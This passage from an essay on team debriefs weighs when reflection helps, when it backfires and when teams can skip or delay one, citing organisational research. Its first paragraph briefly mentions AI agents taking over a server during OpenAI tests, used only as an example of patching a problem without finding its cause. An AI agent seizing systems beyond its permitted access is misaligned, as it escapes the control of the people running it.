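Urgency also tempts people to patch a problem and move on. Research by Edmondson and Anita Tucker, summarised in RSM Discovery (2013), found that people often relied on workarounds without looking for the root cause. OpenAI's responders similarly patched the problem when they rebuilt the server that agents had taken over and restarted the tests. Finding the cause takes longer at first, but it stops the problem from coming back.

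### The case against, and when to skip one

A sceptic could accept all of these remedies and still think that most teams shouldn't debrief. Reflection takes time and energy, and criticism can start arguments. *Why and When Team Reflexivity Contributes to Team Performance* acknowledges that these drawbacks may sometimes offset the gains. The studies that found gains mostly tested debriefs that researchers had planned or supervised, and a tired team working through four questions on its own may benefit much less.

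Bad debriefs can also make later ones worse. Allen and colleagues note that people often complain about meetings because nobody follows up on them. A team that agrees on the same change three times and never makes it will learn that speaking up is pointless. A facilitator who lectures probably has a similar effect. Because people tend to enjoy debriefs, as the Chilean students did, a team may keep holding them after they have stopped helping.

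Drawing false lessons may be the most harmful way a debrief can fail. If the evaluation team had trusted its memory instead of the log, it might have bought new grading software and gone on accepting extra work without moving the deadline. Schippers, West and Edmondson have proposed on theoretical grounds that deliberate reflection can counteract a team's biases. Whether it does so in a given team probably depends on whether members look at evidence that could prove them wrong. Teams should be particularly careful about drawing lessons from outcomes that depend heavily on luck, such as a single grant or veto.

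Teams whose work is easy and going well generally have little to gain from debriefing. Schippers, Homan and van Knippenberg (2013), in *To reflect or not to reflect*, followed 73 teams over time and found that reflection helped mainly those that had started out performing poorly. The study of general practices also advises managers to be cautious about urging reflection on teams with light workloads. Edmondson similarly argues that discussing highly routine work with little need for improvement may only make a team less efficient. But a team can't judge its own performance well if its results take years to arrive, so a research group should be slower than a sales team to conclude that it is doing well.

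A team can reasonably skip a debrief if it won't do similar work again and nobody else could use the lesson. Futrell includes both points in a list of questions for deciding whether to hold a review, along with whether the work went so well that the team would want to repeat it. A team should also skip the discussion if everyone already knows the cause and the team lacks the money or authority to fix it, and instead write to whoever controls the budget.

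In other cases it is better to wait. A surgical team should look after a patient whose condition is getting worse before it debriefs, and people who have just been through something frightening may need rest or support first. If managers are considering disciplining somebody over what happened, that person can't speak freely until the managers have decided.

Routine work that is going well needs fewer debriefs, but a team shouldn't stop completely. It could debrief one episode in five, chosen at random, which would still turn up some problems that nobody had noticed. Choosing at random also prevents the person with the most to hide from deciding which episodes to skip.

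A team that isn't sure whether debriefs are worth the time can try five, about as many linked sessions as The Systems Thinker recommends, and then check which of the agreed changes it has made. If it has made most of them and would keep them, the meetings are probably worth 18 minutes a week. If it has made hardly any, it should stop debriefing until someone has the time and authority to make the changes.
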